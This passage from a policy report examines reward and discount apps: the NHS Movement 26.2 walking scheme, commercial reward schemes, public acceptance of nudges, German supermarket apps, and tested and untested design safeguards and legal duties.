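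Sir Brendan Foster, the Olympic medallist who founded the Great North Run, is developing the scheme. His team includes Sir Keith Mills, who created the Air Miles and Nectar loyalty schemes. NHS England is paying to set it up but not for the rewards, which the organisers hope corporate backers will fund (Ingham, 2026, *NHS to reward people who walk 30 minutes a day*). The organisers want more than 100,000 people to join, and health staff will encourage patients to take part.

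Reports differ on how much walking this involves. Ingham gives 30 minutes a day, while The Leamington Observer's *NHS-Backed Scheme to Reward People for Walking 20 Minutes a Day* gives 20. The lower figure fits the name better, because covering 26.2 miles in 30 days takes about 17 minutes a day at three miles an hour. Walking 30 minutes a day at that speed would cover 45 miles.

The case for the scheme is fairly strong if expectations stay modest. Walking is free and suits many people who would never join a gym. Nearly a quarter of adults, or about 12 million people, do less than half an hour of moderate exercise a week. Eastern Eye's *NHS to reward walkers in new 'marathon a month' challenge* reports that the organisers put the cost of inactivity to the NHS at around £1 billion a year, which is roughly £83 for each of those 12 million people. This crude average suggests that the NHS could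 not recover the cost of generous rewards from its own savings, so it makes some sense to ask companies to pay.

Critics mostly doubt that rewards will reach the people who need them. Chris Till, writing for Cost of Living, argues that fitness trackers and mass sporting events tend to attract people who are already motivated and have time and money to spare. He adds that shop loyalty schemes usually persuade people to choose one product over another, which is much easier than getting them to change a daily routine. One young man who spoke to Ingham's magazine already walks about a marathon a month and said he would happily take a free reward for it. As described so far, the scheme would give him the full reward for walking he already does.

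A related criticism is that lack of motivation may not be the main obstacle. The walking charity Living Streets welcomed the announcement, but its spokeswoman said in *NHS to reward people who walk* that many people lack the freedom to walk. Sonia Pombo of the campaign group Action on Salt & Sugar told Ingham that the government should combine such schemes with stronger prevention measures. These points mean that 100,000 sign-ups would be a poor measure of success. Even if everyone who signed up were inactive, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the inactive population. None of this shows that the scheme will fail, and Till himself thinks encouraging walking is better than many costlier or more intrusive measures.

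Foster hopes that "streaks" will keep people walking, as they keep people using Snapchat and the language app Duolingo. A monthly distance target would be gentler than a daily streak, because someone who rests when ill on Tuesday could make up the missing mile at the weekend instead of losing their streak.

In July the organisers had not yet confirmed the rewards but promised full details in the coming months. Ingham mentions neither an evaluation nor any rules on what sponsors may learn about participants. Checking claims will make it harder to protect privacy. If people can type in their own walks, some will claim vouchers for walks they never took. Accepting only records from phones and watches would mean collecting more data and excluding people without these devices.

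The form of the reward matters too. A £5 gift card is worth about the same to everyone, but a 10 per cent discount on running shoes is worth nothing to someone who can't afford the discounted price. A sponsor may still prefer the discount because it brings in customers. When a doctor recommends the scheme, some of the patient's trust in the doctor may also pass to the company whose logo is on the voucher.

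The January start will make the results harder to interpret. People make New Year's resolutions, and the days get longer and warmer, so participants would probably walk more by April even without vouchers. The organisers could account for this by offering vouchers to only a randomly chosen half of those who join in the first three months. The Wolverhampton trial showed that English health authorities can run this kind of comparison.

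### Assistants that shop for their users

Personal AI agents, which can do tasks such as shopping for a user, may take over some of what reward apps do. Meta launched one called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. The same day, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such agents as it does to any other product, so companies must not mislead people about them or leave out key information. The regulator expects similar products within months.

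The statement came before British users had much experience of Muse, and it is not evidence that the agent steers anyone towards sponsors. A conflict of interest is still possible. Mira can ignore a coffee coupon on her phone, but if she asks an agent to order her breakfast and a café has paid the agent's operator, she may never see the alternatives.

### Who paid and what they paid for

The five reward schemes differ in both respects.

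| Scheme | Money behind it | What people were rewarded or pressed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | A commercial platform | Watch, like, follow and invite friends | Withdrawn from the EU in 2024 |
| Shein's points | A commercial retailer | Engage with the shop | EU investigation opened in February 2026 |
| Temu's games | A commercial marketplace | Play before shopping | Temu agreed to remove forced games in the EU |
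| Carrot Rewards | Governments and a private company | Take health quizzes, refer friends and walk | Cut its rewards, closed in 2019 |
| Movement 26.2 | NHS set-up money, with companies to fund rewards | Walk a marathon a month | Due to start in January 2027 |

Regulators intervened in the three commercial schemes, but public funding doesn't guarantee good design. European regulators concentrate on the largest platforms, so a smaller app with the same features might escape their attention. Carrot's tasks were also surprisingly similar to TikTok Lite's, as both apps rewarded people for bringing in friends and for spending time looking at a screen.

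A more important difference is the time each takes. Doing every quiz that Carrot offered in the first five weeks would have taken a few minutes a week, whereas watching videos can fill an evening. People rewarded for a small, fixed task can put the phone down once they have done it, so an operator that wants them to keep scrolling has little reason to offer such a reward. Rewards for walking have the further advantage that the benefit occurs outside the app.

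The source of the money also affects how long a scheme can last. A video platform that rewards people for watching can cover the points with advertising income from the extra viewing. A successful walking scheme saves the health service money and benefits the walkers, but the company that bought the vouchers gets only publicity and perhaps some customers. Carrot had to cut its rewards just as it was becoming popular. Movement 26.2 could face the same problem if it becomes popular, and its sponsors would then have a reason to prefer discounts that bring walkers into their shops.

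## What users say they want and accept

Most users of discount apps say they benefit from them. In most countries surveyed, majorities also approve of governments nudging people towards healthier or greener choices. Operators can fairly cite both findings, but how strongly they support the operators' case depends on what people thought they were approving.

### Approval of nudges

Sunstein and the economist Lucia Reisch, with various colleagues, have asked people in different countries about the same 15 nudges on health, safety and the environment. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion* reports that these online surveys have covered 18 nations since 2014. The nudges include calorie labels on menus, encouragement to use green energy and a meat-free day in public canteens. Respondents see each one as a hypothetical policy and either approve or disapprove.

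*A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) found strong majority support for nudges in seven of eight countries, with Japan the exception. *Trusting Nudges* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2019) surveyed about 5,500 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States and again found majority support, highest in South Korea and lowest in Denmark. An earlier wave found 80 to 90 per cent approval in China, though people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a survey company that they dislike an official policy.

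People who trusted public institutions approved of more nudges. Sunstein and colleagues asked people to rate ten institutions, such as the courts and parliament, from 1 to 7, and added up the ratings. They estimate that an otherwise average person with the lowest possible total has about a 55 per cent chance of approving the encouragement of green energy, compared with almost 95 per cent for someone with the highest. Overall, the effect is smaller, as their regression implies that the most trusting person would approve about three more of the 15 nudges than the least trusting. If trust causes the approval, it is partly circular for an agency to cite approval as evidence that people should trust it.

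People were less keen on nudges against their own habits. Smokers tended to disapprove of anti-smoking campaigns, and frequent meat-eaters tended to disapprove of the meat-free day. So when an app targets a minority, majority support for its nudges may come largely from people they would never affect.

People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In earlier research that Sunstein and colleagues review, people who compared two kinds of nudges side by side preferred those that inform them to those that work without much thought, such as default options. When people judged each nudge separately, they approved of both kinds about equally.

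The surveys give Mira's rail agency some reason to think passengers would accept a sign about quieter trains. But because none of the 15 policies pays anybody or adapts to the individual, the surveys don't show whether passengers would accept software that learns when each of them is most likely to give in.

### Paying people to be healthy

*Incentives in prevention*, a Local Government Association briefing for English councils, summarises work by the public health research centre Fuse on how acceptable people find health incentives. People find them more acceptable if they seem fair, if taking part is voluntary and if no group faces discrimination. They also prefer vouchers to cash, and they prefer schemes presented as enabling healthy choices to those presented as rewards or punishments.

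Fairness is difficult because the most effective scheme may pay people whom others think undeserving. In 2023 Cheshire East Council began offering vouchers worth up to £400 to pregnant women who stopped smoking, and up to £200 to members of their households. A woman who has never smoked gets nothing, just as an optimised travel scheme gives nothing to someone who has always taken the bus. But the Local Government Association cites a review in which 13 in 100 pregnant women stopped smoking long-term with incentives, compared with 6 in 100 without. Those results might change the minds of some people who object to paying smokers.

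Whether a scheme is voluntary also depends on how much a person needs the money. A woman who dislikes the tests that prove she has stopped smoking will find it much harder to turn down £400 if she is behind with the rent than if she is well off. The association warns that some groups may feel pressure to join despite their reservations.

The preference about framing is the least useful guide to whether a scheme deserves support. A cinema ticket for walking is a reward whatever it is called, so an operator can gain approval by rewording the leaflet without changing the scheme. The preference for vouchers is also a poor guide. Cash would buy the recipient anything a voucher would and more, so people who favour vouchers are presumably thinking about how somebody else might spend the money.

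### Discount apps in German supermarkets

German surveys cover reward apps more directly, because many supermarkets there have moved their discounts into apps. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Lebensmitteleinkauf* reports a YouGov survey of 2,040 adults from late August 2026. Three in four use such apps, and half do so at least once a week. Among users, 93 per cent said the apps save them money and 72 per cent said the apps give them relevant individual offers.

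Other surveys find similar levels of use. *Zwei Drittel nutzen Apps beim Lebensmitteleinkauf* (2026), by the digital industry's trade association Bitkom, puts use at 67 per cent of internet users. *Supermarkt-Apps* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reports 78 per cent in an autumn 2025 survey of 1,000 internet users.

The savings are small. Each app saves a person about 1 per cent of their total grocery spending on average, according to an analysis by the price-comparison service Smhaggle cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Someone who spends €400 a month would save roughly €4 with one app and perhaps €16 with four. vzbv's *Wie Supermarkt-Apps den Einkauf verändern* (2025) gives a range of 0.75 to 2.29 per cent, depending on the app. So the 93 per cent are probably right that they save something, but a survey that asked how much they save would be more informative.

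Many users also say that they buy more than they otherwise would. The figures come from vzbv's survey (one of them as reported in *Rabatte mittels Supermarkt-Apps*, 2026), a 2024 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher that vzbv cites, and an October 2026 report that Hesse (2026) describes in *IDH-Konsumentenreport 2026*.

| What people said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Points or discounts sometimes influence their shopping | 66% | vzbv |
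| Points or discounts always influence it | 14% | vzbv |
| They bought extra things in the past two years to get app offers | 67% | *Rabatte mittels Supermarkt-Apps* |
| They buy more with shops' apps | 50% | Simon-Kucher |
| They at least occasionally buy more than planned | 94% | Hesse |
| Loyalty schemes occasionally lead them to buy extra | 43% | Hesse |

The 94 per cent figure is the most eye-catching and the least informative about apps. It comes from the Initiative Digitale Handelskommunikation (IDH), an industry group for digital retail marketing, which surveyed 3,372 users of the shopping-offer apps Bonial, marktguru and Shopfully. As Hesse points out, these people probably pay unusual attention to offers and don't represent the population. The question was also very broad, since nearly everybody has at some time bought something they hadn't planned to, and 72 per cent of respondents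 said their unplanned purchases happen mainly in physical shops. The 43 per cent figure for loyalty schemes is more relevant.

Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, warns that offers lead people to buy things they don't need, though some shoppers may just be stocking up. Nearly half of IDH's respondents said they spend €5 to €15 more than intended when this happens. The extra spending on one trip could exceed what an app saves in a month, though the shopper also gets groceries for that money.

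In IDH's survey, only about 10 per cent of respondents said personalised recommendations prompt them to buy on impulse, compared with 41 per cent for coupons and discounts on the next purchase and 46 per cent for promotional displays in shops. This result suits firms that sell space for ordinary offers, but it may understate the influence of personalisation because it relies on people recognising it. A shopper who gets a coupon for her usual yoghurt would probably tick "coupon", even if an algorithm chose it. Shoppers also can't report how much the targeting swayed them if, like those in the shopping-mall experiment, they never see the untargeted alternative.

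### People without the app

Consumer advocates' main complaint is about how the apps affect people who don't use them. Some shops now display one price for everybody and a lower one for app users. vzbv argues that this penalises people who have no smartphone, can't use one well or don't want to hand over their data. When the supermarket chain Rewe introduced its bonus app, it also ended its paper sticker booklets, in July 2025. A few schemes still offer physical loyalty cards, but even those require an email address.

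In Germany, 2.8 million people aged 16 to 74, or 4 per cent of that age group, have never used the internet. The share rises to 12 per cent among people aged 65 to 74. About a fifth of people over 65 are at risk of poverty, so the people who can't get the discounts include some who would benefit most from them.

These people are a minority of those without the apps, however. When vzbv asked non-users for their reasons, the most common was a lack of interest, at 42 per cent. Another 29 per cent were unwilling to share personal data. Among those unwilling to share data, 40 per cent said they would use an app that required no registration or personal details, and 47 per cent said they still would not. Only about 60 people gave this reason, so the split is rough, but it suggests that some people who cite privacy have other reasons as well.

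vzbv argues both that the apps save people very little and that missing out on them is a serious disadvantage, and these claims are in tension. If the average saving is 1 per cent, a pensioner who spends €250 a month loses about €2.50 a month for each app she can't use. The loss could be larger if shops raise their ordinary prices to pay for the app discounts, but vzbv offers no evidence that they do. Its argument about equal treatment is better. An older customer may have no practical way to avoid being charged more than the next customer for the same butter, which is galling even if the difference is 20 cents.

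Lidl replies that its app is a free and voluntary extra, and that shoppers can save without it but save more with it (Hesse, 2026, *Lidl Plus vor Gericht*). Aldi offers no app discounts and has run a campaign promising one price for all, so people who live near an Aldi have an alternative. The courts have not settled the dispute. Judges rejected vzbv's claims against the discount chains Netto and Penny partly for lack of evidence, and those cases may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In September 2026 a court in Brandenburg dismissed the claim against Lidl because it lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether app-only discounts are lawful.

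### Eight people who did not mind

In 2017 the American nonprofit Superbloom, then called Simply Secure, interviewed eight frequent users of shopping and loyalty apps around San Francisco. The researchers expected people not to know what data the apps collected. They planned to show participants the location and contact settings on their own phones, and thought the resulting outrage would start a discussion.

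None of the eight users was surprised, and all of them knew about the settings and had changed some, often refusing access to one app they distrusted while allowing it to others. They liked the apps, partly for unselfish reasons. One man used a supermarket's discounts to buy food for a treatment centre where he volunteered, which he said he could not otherwise afford to do. Two others used the Starbucks app because it let them tip the staff, which they could not do when paying by card.

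Interviews with eight enthusiasts can't show how common such views are, and three of the eight worked in technology marketing. But the interviews are evidence against the idea that people accept data collection only because they haven't noticed it. They also show that approval can be mixed. All eight said they could not stay in the area without working hard to save money. A graduate student with a Muslim name, who was regularly asked where they were really from, expressed acceptance more than enthusiasm, calling the use of retail apps "a requirement for participating in modern society".

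### Why approval is weak evidence of trustworthiness

Users can only approve of what they know about. In vzbv's survey, 69 per cent of app users knew that shops analyse their data, but only 18 per cent said they had read the terms in full. Users who know their data is analysed may still not know why. When vzbv examined Lidl's app, the company said on the registration screen that it wanted a date of birth and mobile number to protect the customer's account. Users had to tap "learn more" to discover that the date of birth could also be used for profiling.

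People answer differently when a survey names the practice. In a 2024 survey that vzbv cites, 70 per cent opposed letting companies combine data into profiles for personalised advertising. A year later, 78 per cent of a different sample were using supermarket apps, several of which can build such profiles. Presumably some people dislike profiling but think the discounts are worth it, while others have not connected the apps with profiling. Mira may be delighted with her free coffee but feel differently once she learns how the app chose when to offer it. An operator could find out by explaining its targeting to a random half of its users before asking all of them what they think.

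Satisfaction may also reflect the reward more than how the operator behaves. Passengers whom BART paid to travel off-peak had an obvious reason to like the scheme. Retail researchers quoted by Ostfriesen-Zeitung say that German shoppers have an average of 4.2 retailers' apps and often switch between them for the best deal. People who choose an app for its discounts are probably rating the discounts when they rate the app, so a careless operator with generous coupons could easily score better than a careful one with small coupons.

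Approval also means less when refusing is expensive. If a shop charges €3 for cheese with the app and €4 without it, a customer who installs the app has shown that she prefers paying €3 to paying €4. She might have preferred to pay €3 without the data collection, but the shop didn't offer that. High usage figures don't show how many users are like her and how many are happy to share everything.

### The charge of paternalism

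Defenders of reward apps can argue that adults are entitled to decide whether a coupon is worth their data. Most of vzbv's respondents know that offers influence them, and over half of IDH's said they add something unplanned on almost every shopping trip, but they still use the apps. Superbloom's researchers called their participants' opposition to privacy measures "disappointing" and concluded that more had to be done to raise awareness. A participant could fairly object that the researchers had asked for an opinion and then treated it as a misunderstanding.

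This objection is strongest against bans. vzbv wants to ban tracking and profiling for advertising, which would stop a well-informed shopper from trading data for a larger discount. It also wants shops to open their bonus schemes to people who refuse to share their data for advertising. This would give shoppers a choice they currently lack, although shops might respond by cutting everyone's discounts.

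A customer's approval of Lidl's app deserves respect, but she can't give it on behalf of a neighbour who pays more because he has no phone. Checking an operator's claims still leaves users free to choose, since someone who learns that an app saves her about 1 per cent can still keep it.

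## Design safeguards and how well they have been tested

Researchers have run large experiments on some of the safeguards proposed for reward apps, though usually on social media or with hypothetical choices. Others are sensible but untested. An operator can defeat almost any safeguard while appearing to comply, so the details of each one matter.

### Telling people about the nudge

A notice telling users that an app is steering them, and why, addresses the complaint about hidden influence, but an agency might fear that it would also stop the steering from working. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that defaults (preselected options) "typically work best in the dark".

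In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of The New York Times. Participants filled in a hypothetical form about the care they would want if they were near death and too ill to say. The form covered five treatments, such as dialysis, and came with answers already ticked. A random draw decided whether the ticks favoured prolonging life or avoiding discomfort. Some participants learned about the ticks before they began and the rest only after they finished. Everybody then answered again on a form with nothing ticked.

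| When people learned about the ticks | Chose comfort when the form favoured comfort | Chose comfort when the form favoured prolonging life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 47% | 30% | 17 points |
| Before choosing | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| After choosing, then chose again | 47% | 36% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still had an effect despite the warning, but the warning reduced that effect by about two-fifths.

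The last row suggests that telling people does not fully restore their choice. These participants knew that the ticks on their first form were random, and they had a fresh form to fill in, yet their answers still depended on which form they had seen first. Perhaps the ticks had led them to think of reasons for one answer, and they still found those reasons convincing.

Later experiments mostly show that disclosure does little to weaken a nudge. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage is uncertain because it disappears among the experiments that also had a group with no nudge, and different corrections for unpublished results put it anywhere from just below zero to 0.40. Some notices also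 asked people outright to help the researchers, so they did more than disclose the nudge. In the only two field studies, both about food, disclosure made almost no difference.

One reason nudges still work when disclosed is that many people don't take in the notice. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports several studies in which about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice. A notice can also persuade people by telling them what the organiser hopes they will do. In one experiment, the notice seemed to have a larger effect than the default it described. Resentment seems to matter less than critics expected. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested default contributions to climate protection and found no evidence that people's resistance to pressure affected how they responded to disclosure.

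There are exceptions, such as an experiment cited by Michaelsen in which the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent when they learned about the default. In some other studies, people thought worse of the organiser if they found out only afterwards, so an operator has a practical reason to tell them first.

This is encouraging for an honest rail agency, which can probably explain what it is doing without losing much of the effect. But it also means that a trick may still work on shoppers after it has been disclosed. The American Marketing Association's *Managing Defaults* raises the same problem, and the question of how else policymakers could protect consumers from defaults that don't serve them.

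Defaults account for 88 per cent of the effects that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues analysed, so their study provides little evidence about personalised coupons. A disclosure such as "We sent this at 7.40 because you are usually in a hurry then" might put people off much more than a note about a pre-ticked box. An operator can also hide such a disclosure. The OECD's *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness* warns that small screens and too much information limit what people absorb, and that businesses may aim only for technical compliance.

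### Limits that users set

The evidence for self-imposed limits is stronger. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults had an app on their phones that recorded screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately.

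Limits were optional, but 78 per cent of people set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting feature reduced time on social media and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. This is better evidence of what they wanted than a survey answer, because real money was at stake.

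The group reported less compulsive phone use, but a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* and by the same researchers, puts the gain in overall wellbeing at a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. The limits evidently helped people keep to their plans, though it is unclear whether they made anyone happier.

Participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and its surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal. The researchers expect that just offering the feature would have had less effect. Unlike most companies that offer such tools, the researchers earned nothing from screen time. TikTok's own reminders and time limits may lead some users to spend longer on the app, according to the University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025).

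A limit must be firm enough to change behaviour but still leave people a way out. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit immediately. Allcott and colleagues randomly gave some participants a delay of two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, reasoning that the temptation might pass while they waited.

A delay of even a few seconds may help people use an app less. *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, reports a trial in which 269 teenagers used an app that interrupted them when they opened social media. A six-second wait reduced their daily use by 36 per cent, and having to state how long they planned to stay reduced it by 31 per cent. Questions about their reasons and feelings had little effect, but these appeared only every fifth time they opened social media. The teenagers' satisfaction with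 social media did not change.

The study measured these reductions against each group's first two weeks and had no comparison group without interruptions. Use might have fallen anyway, but the small change in the group that answered questions makes this less likely. Stating a planned time helped teenagers with low self-control most, cutting their use by 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among those with high self-control. This is encouraging for reward apps, because people who struggle to resist offers have the most to lose from them.

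Letting people choose their own limit probably matters. When researchers asked young adults to cut their social media use sharply, most struggled to comply, and those who managed it reported no greater improvement in wellbeing than people who carried on as normal (ConsumerAffairs, *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need*, 2026).

All these experiments concern screen time. The nearest equivalent for a reward app would be a cap on weekly offers or on spending with coupons. The app could apply a stricter cap immediately but delay a looser one until the next day.

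Allcott and colleagues also showed that a reward can help users cut back. They paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day lower four to six weeks after the payments ended. A shopping app could similarly reward customers for keeping to a budget, though few shops would want to fund such rewards.

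### Switching personalisation off

In *Contesting personalized recommender systems*, a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20 per cent said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. If a similar share of reward-app users opted out of profiling, an operator could let them keep their discounts and still have most users' data to learn from.

Operators can make an off switch ineffective by making it hard to find or by not keeping the user's choice. EU law requires Facebook and Instagram to offer feeds that don't rely on profiling, and an Amsterdam court ruled on both faults in a case about these feeds in October 2025. Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026 and appealed, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). By contrast, the Finnish innovation fund Sitra gives LinkedIn's switch five out of five for usability in *How to turn off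 recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, because users can turn personalisation off temporarily or by default.

Giving people control can please them without improving what they experience. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed participants identical posts from a fictional social media platform and gave half of them the option to filter out toxic political content. The offer alone raised satisfaction with the platform. But people who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were not offered it. An operator could therefore gain goodwill by adding settings that change very little.

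Field tests of less personalised feeds have mostly looked at politics. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* recounts that Meta tested chronological feeds and other changes during the 2020 US election, and that none of them reduced polarisation. We can infer little about coupons from these results. People who turn off personalisation in a reward app should still get a reasonable reward, such as the same off-peak discount for everybody. Mira, for example, shouldn't lose her free coffee because she refuses to share her travel history.

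### What the algorithm maximises and who pays

Publishing the objective lets outsiders compare an app's stated purpose with what its software rewards. *Better Feeds*, from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, recommends that platforms disclose the data and weights their recommender systems use, how they measure long-term value to users, and how they judge their own product teams. The last disclosure matters because an agency could publish a good formula and still pay staff bonuses for redeemed coupons, and staff would then find ways to get more coupons redeemed.

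Firms may object that their weights are trade secrets. iSchools, an association of university information schools, suggests firms could report which quarter of the range each weight falls in. That would reveal too little about an app with mixed aims. In the earlier café example, relieving crowding had more weight than the café's margin, yet the coupon went to the impulsive buyer.

A more useful figure would be the share of offers that would have gone to someone else if the operator had ignored the funder's interests. The operator could calculate this by running the allocation with and without those interests, and would not have to reveal any weights.

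Naming the funder on each offer would show Mira which suggestions are paid for, but it would not stop the funder from influencing who gets them. To prevent that, the café could pay a fixed monthly sum for 1,000 coffees and let the agency decide who receives them. The café's money would then add to the budget without counting toward the score.

This separation can break down. The café could identify customers when they redeem their coupons, though anonymous codes would make this harder. It could also threaten not to renew its sponsorship unless the offers reached bigger spenders. An agency with several sponsors could resist that pressure more easily than one with a single sponsor.

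Some rewards should be banned outright. Good candidates are points for screen time, streaks that count purchases, and any offer timed to a person's mood. Banning harmful targeting is harder, because the operator may not know which users are vulnerable. A weekly cap on offers for every user avoids this problem by limiting how far the software can exploit anyone's responsiveness, whatever its cause.

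Other safeguards change the ranking itself, for example by promoting less popular venues or withholding suggestions that users may regret. Researchers have tested both only in simulations.

### Measuring what would have happened anyway

A permanent control group, which never gets offers, shows whether a scheme is still changing behaviour years after its launch. Facebook has kept a similar group since 2013. Its software uses the number given to each new user to select one in 200, effectively at random, and those selected never see adverts in the main feed. The group has roughly 14.5 million members, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media. Or do they?*.

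Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how adverts affect the value users place on Facebook, which is more meaningful than clicks. In 2022, they offered 53,083 users randomly chosen sums between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and some of the offers were real. The median user who saw no adverts wanted $31.95, and the median user who saw them wanted $31.04. The survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $3.18, so adverts seem to do the average user little harm, or to bring benefits that make up for the annoyance.

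The survey reached only active users, so it missed anyone whom adverts had already driven away. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta at the time, and the team registered the survey in advance but not the original experiment. The design is still a good model for reward apps, which could ask people with and without offers how much they would need to be paid to give up the app, as well as counting their purchases.

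A city would need to put a larger share of its users in the control group than Facebook did. Suppose a city's app has 100,000 users, and the city wants to know whether each one travels mostly at peak times. If about half do, then with Facebook's share of 0.5%, or 500 users, the city could reliably detect only a difference of about six percentage points or more. With 5,000 users in the control group, it could detect a difference of about two points.

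KGI recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months at a time, publish the overall results and have an independent party audit them. Operators should also choose their main outcomes in advance, because changing them later invites suspicion even when there is a good reason, as the Wolverhampton trial showed.

To find out whether crowding fell, the agency would have to count all passengers, because a control group can't show this. Ideally, it would also start the offers at different times at different stations. KGI also wants platforms to measure harm to groups at particular risk. For a rail app, these should include people without smartphones and poorer passengers who can't change their hours, since average results can improve even if these groups get nothing.

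Outside researchers can sometimes run tests without a company's help. In *Social media advertising loads as prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues asked 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension that hid nearly all adverts or replaced the narrowly targeted ones. Altering a phone app in this way would be much harder, so independent evaluators of reward apps will usually need the operator's cooperation. A public funder can make cooperation a condition of payment.

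### Who can object

Measurement helps only if someone can act on the results. A panel of users and people without the app could do so if it has a say before the agency sets the objective. An operator could easily undermine the panel by picking agreeable members or consulting them after the launch. Choosing some members by lot and requiring the panel's consent to any change in the objective would make both harder.

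Auditors need similar protection. If the operator chooses and pays them, they have a reason to avoid awkward questions. The council could appoint them instead and give them access to the allocation software as well as the app's screens.

Users need a way to contest decisions. Mira might find that the app has credited her points to someone else, or has classed her as a driver because she was ill for a month and took no trains. She should be able to see the record, correct it and get an answer from a person by a set date, before her points expire.

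The closure of Carrot Rewards shows why an operator needs a plan for its data before it runs out of money. The contract could require deletion within, say, 60 days of closure and forbid the operator from selling the records. A bankrupt firm may have no staff left to delete the data, so the funder would be wise to set aside money for deletion at the start and keep the power to order it.

### What Mira would see

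With these safeguards, Mira's rail app might show her the following offer.

| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Offer | Take the 8.50 tomorrow instead of the 8.10 and get a free coffee. You will arrive about 40 minutes later. |
| Reason | The 8.10 is crowded, and your ticket records show that you usually take it. |
| Funder | The station café pays for the coffee. It can't choose who gets offers or see your journeys. |
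| Timing | Everyone gets offers at 6 p.m. the day before. |
| Choices | Accept. No thanks. See all offers. Limit my offers. Use the standard discount without my travel history. |

The evening message gives her time to think and removes the temptation to catch her in a hurry. The full list of offers matters because a recommender that filters options out entirely takes away some freedom of choice, as Jesse and Jannach point out.

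The agency would publish a report every three months. Suppose 90,000 of its 100,000 users can get personal offers, 5,000 get only the standard discount and 5,000 get nothing. In one month, the first group makes 900,000 morning trips and redeems 36,000 coffees costing £90,000. The busiest trains carry 28.5 per cent of those trips, compared with 30 per cent of the trips made by the group that gets nothing.

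That difference of 1.5 percentage points means the offers moved about 13,500 trips, at £6.67 each. Counting redemptions would have given 36,000 trips at £2.50 each. If the plausible range for the difference is 0.5 to 2.5 points, the cost per moved trip could be from £4 to £20, and the report should give this range. It should also compare the personal offers with the standard discount, to show whether the personal offers justify keeping travel histories.

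The same report would list the funders, what each paid, and the share of offers redirected to suit the café, which should be zero. It would give passenger counts for the 8.10 and the 8.50, including people without the app, and show which neighbourhoods received the rewards. It would also include complaints, the auditor's findings and any change to the objective since the last report.

### How far each safeguard has been tested

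In the table, "tested in the field" means someone has tried the safeguard or a close equivalent in real life, whether or not it worked. "Only proposed" means the case for the safeguard rests on argument or past failures.

| Safeguard | Status | What the evidence covers | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users about the steering | Tested in the field | Two studies of food choices; otherwise mostly online tests of defaults | Write a notice that few people understand |
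| Limits set by users | Tested in the field | Screen time | Allow instant overrides |
| Switching off personalisation | Tested in the field | Social media feeds and political attitudes | Hide the switch or withdraw the reward |
| Promoting less popular venues | Tested only in simulation | Restaurant visits | Set the bonus too low to matter |
| Withholding suggestions that users may regret | Tested only in simulation | Trips in an artificial city | Set a lenient threshold |
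| Publishing the objective | Only proposed | – | Judge staff by a different measure |
| Naming the funder of each offer | Only proposed | – | Use a vague label such as "partner" |
| Keeping funders away from targeting | Only proposed | – | Let sponsors apply pressure at renewal |
| Barring harmful rewards and targets | Only proposed | – | Let the algorithm find substitutes |
| Permanent control group | Tested in the field | Adverts on Facebook | Make the group too small |
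| Outcomes fixed in advance and independent evaluation | Tested in the field | Health rewards in Wolverhampton | Emphasise a different analysis afterwards |
| Regular reporting on non-users and poorer groups | Only proposed | – | Publish only averages |
| User representation | Only proposed | – | Consult after the launch |
| Outside audit | Tested in the field | Screens on British shopping platforms | Restrict access to the software |
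| Right to contest | Only proposed | – | Answer after the points expire |
| Data plan for closure | Only proposed | – | Leave no money to carry it out |

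## Legal duties and outside enforcement

Operators can drop voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient. The law requires some safeguards, but legislators wrote it mostly with social networks and online shops in mind, so a reward app's duties depend a good deal on who runs it.

### What the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the European Commission pursued TikTok Lite, applies most of its design rules only to online platforms. These are services that store information from their users and show it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces with outside sellers. A supermarket's app that promotes only its own groceries is not a platform, and the rail agency's app probably isn't either. An app where any café in the city could post its own vouchers probably would be, though small firms are exempt from most of these rules.

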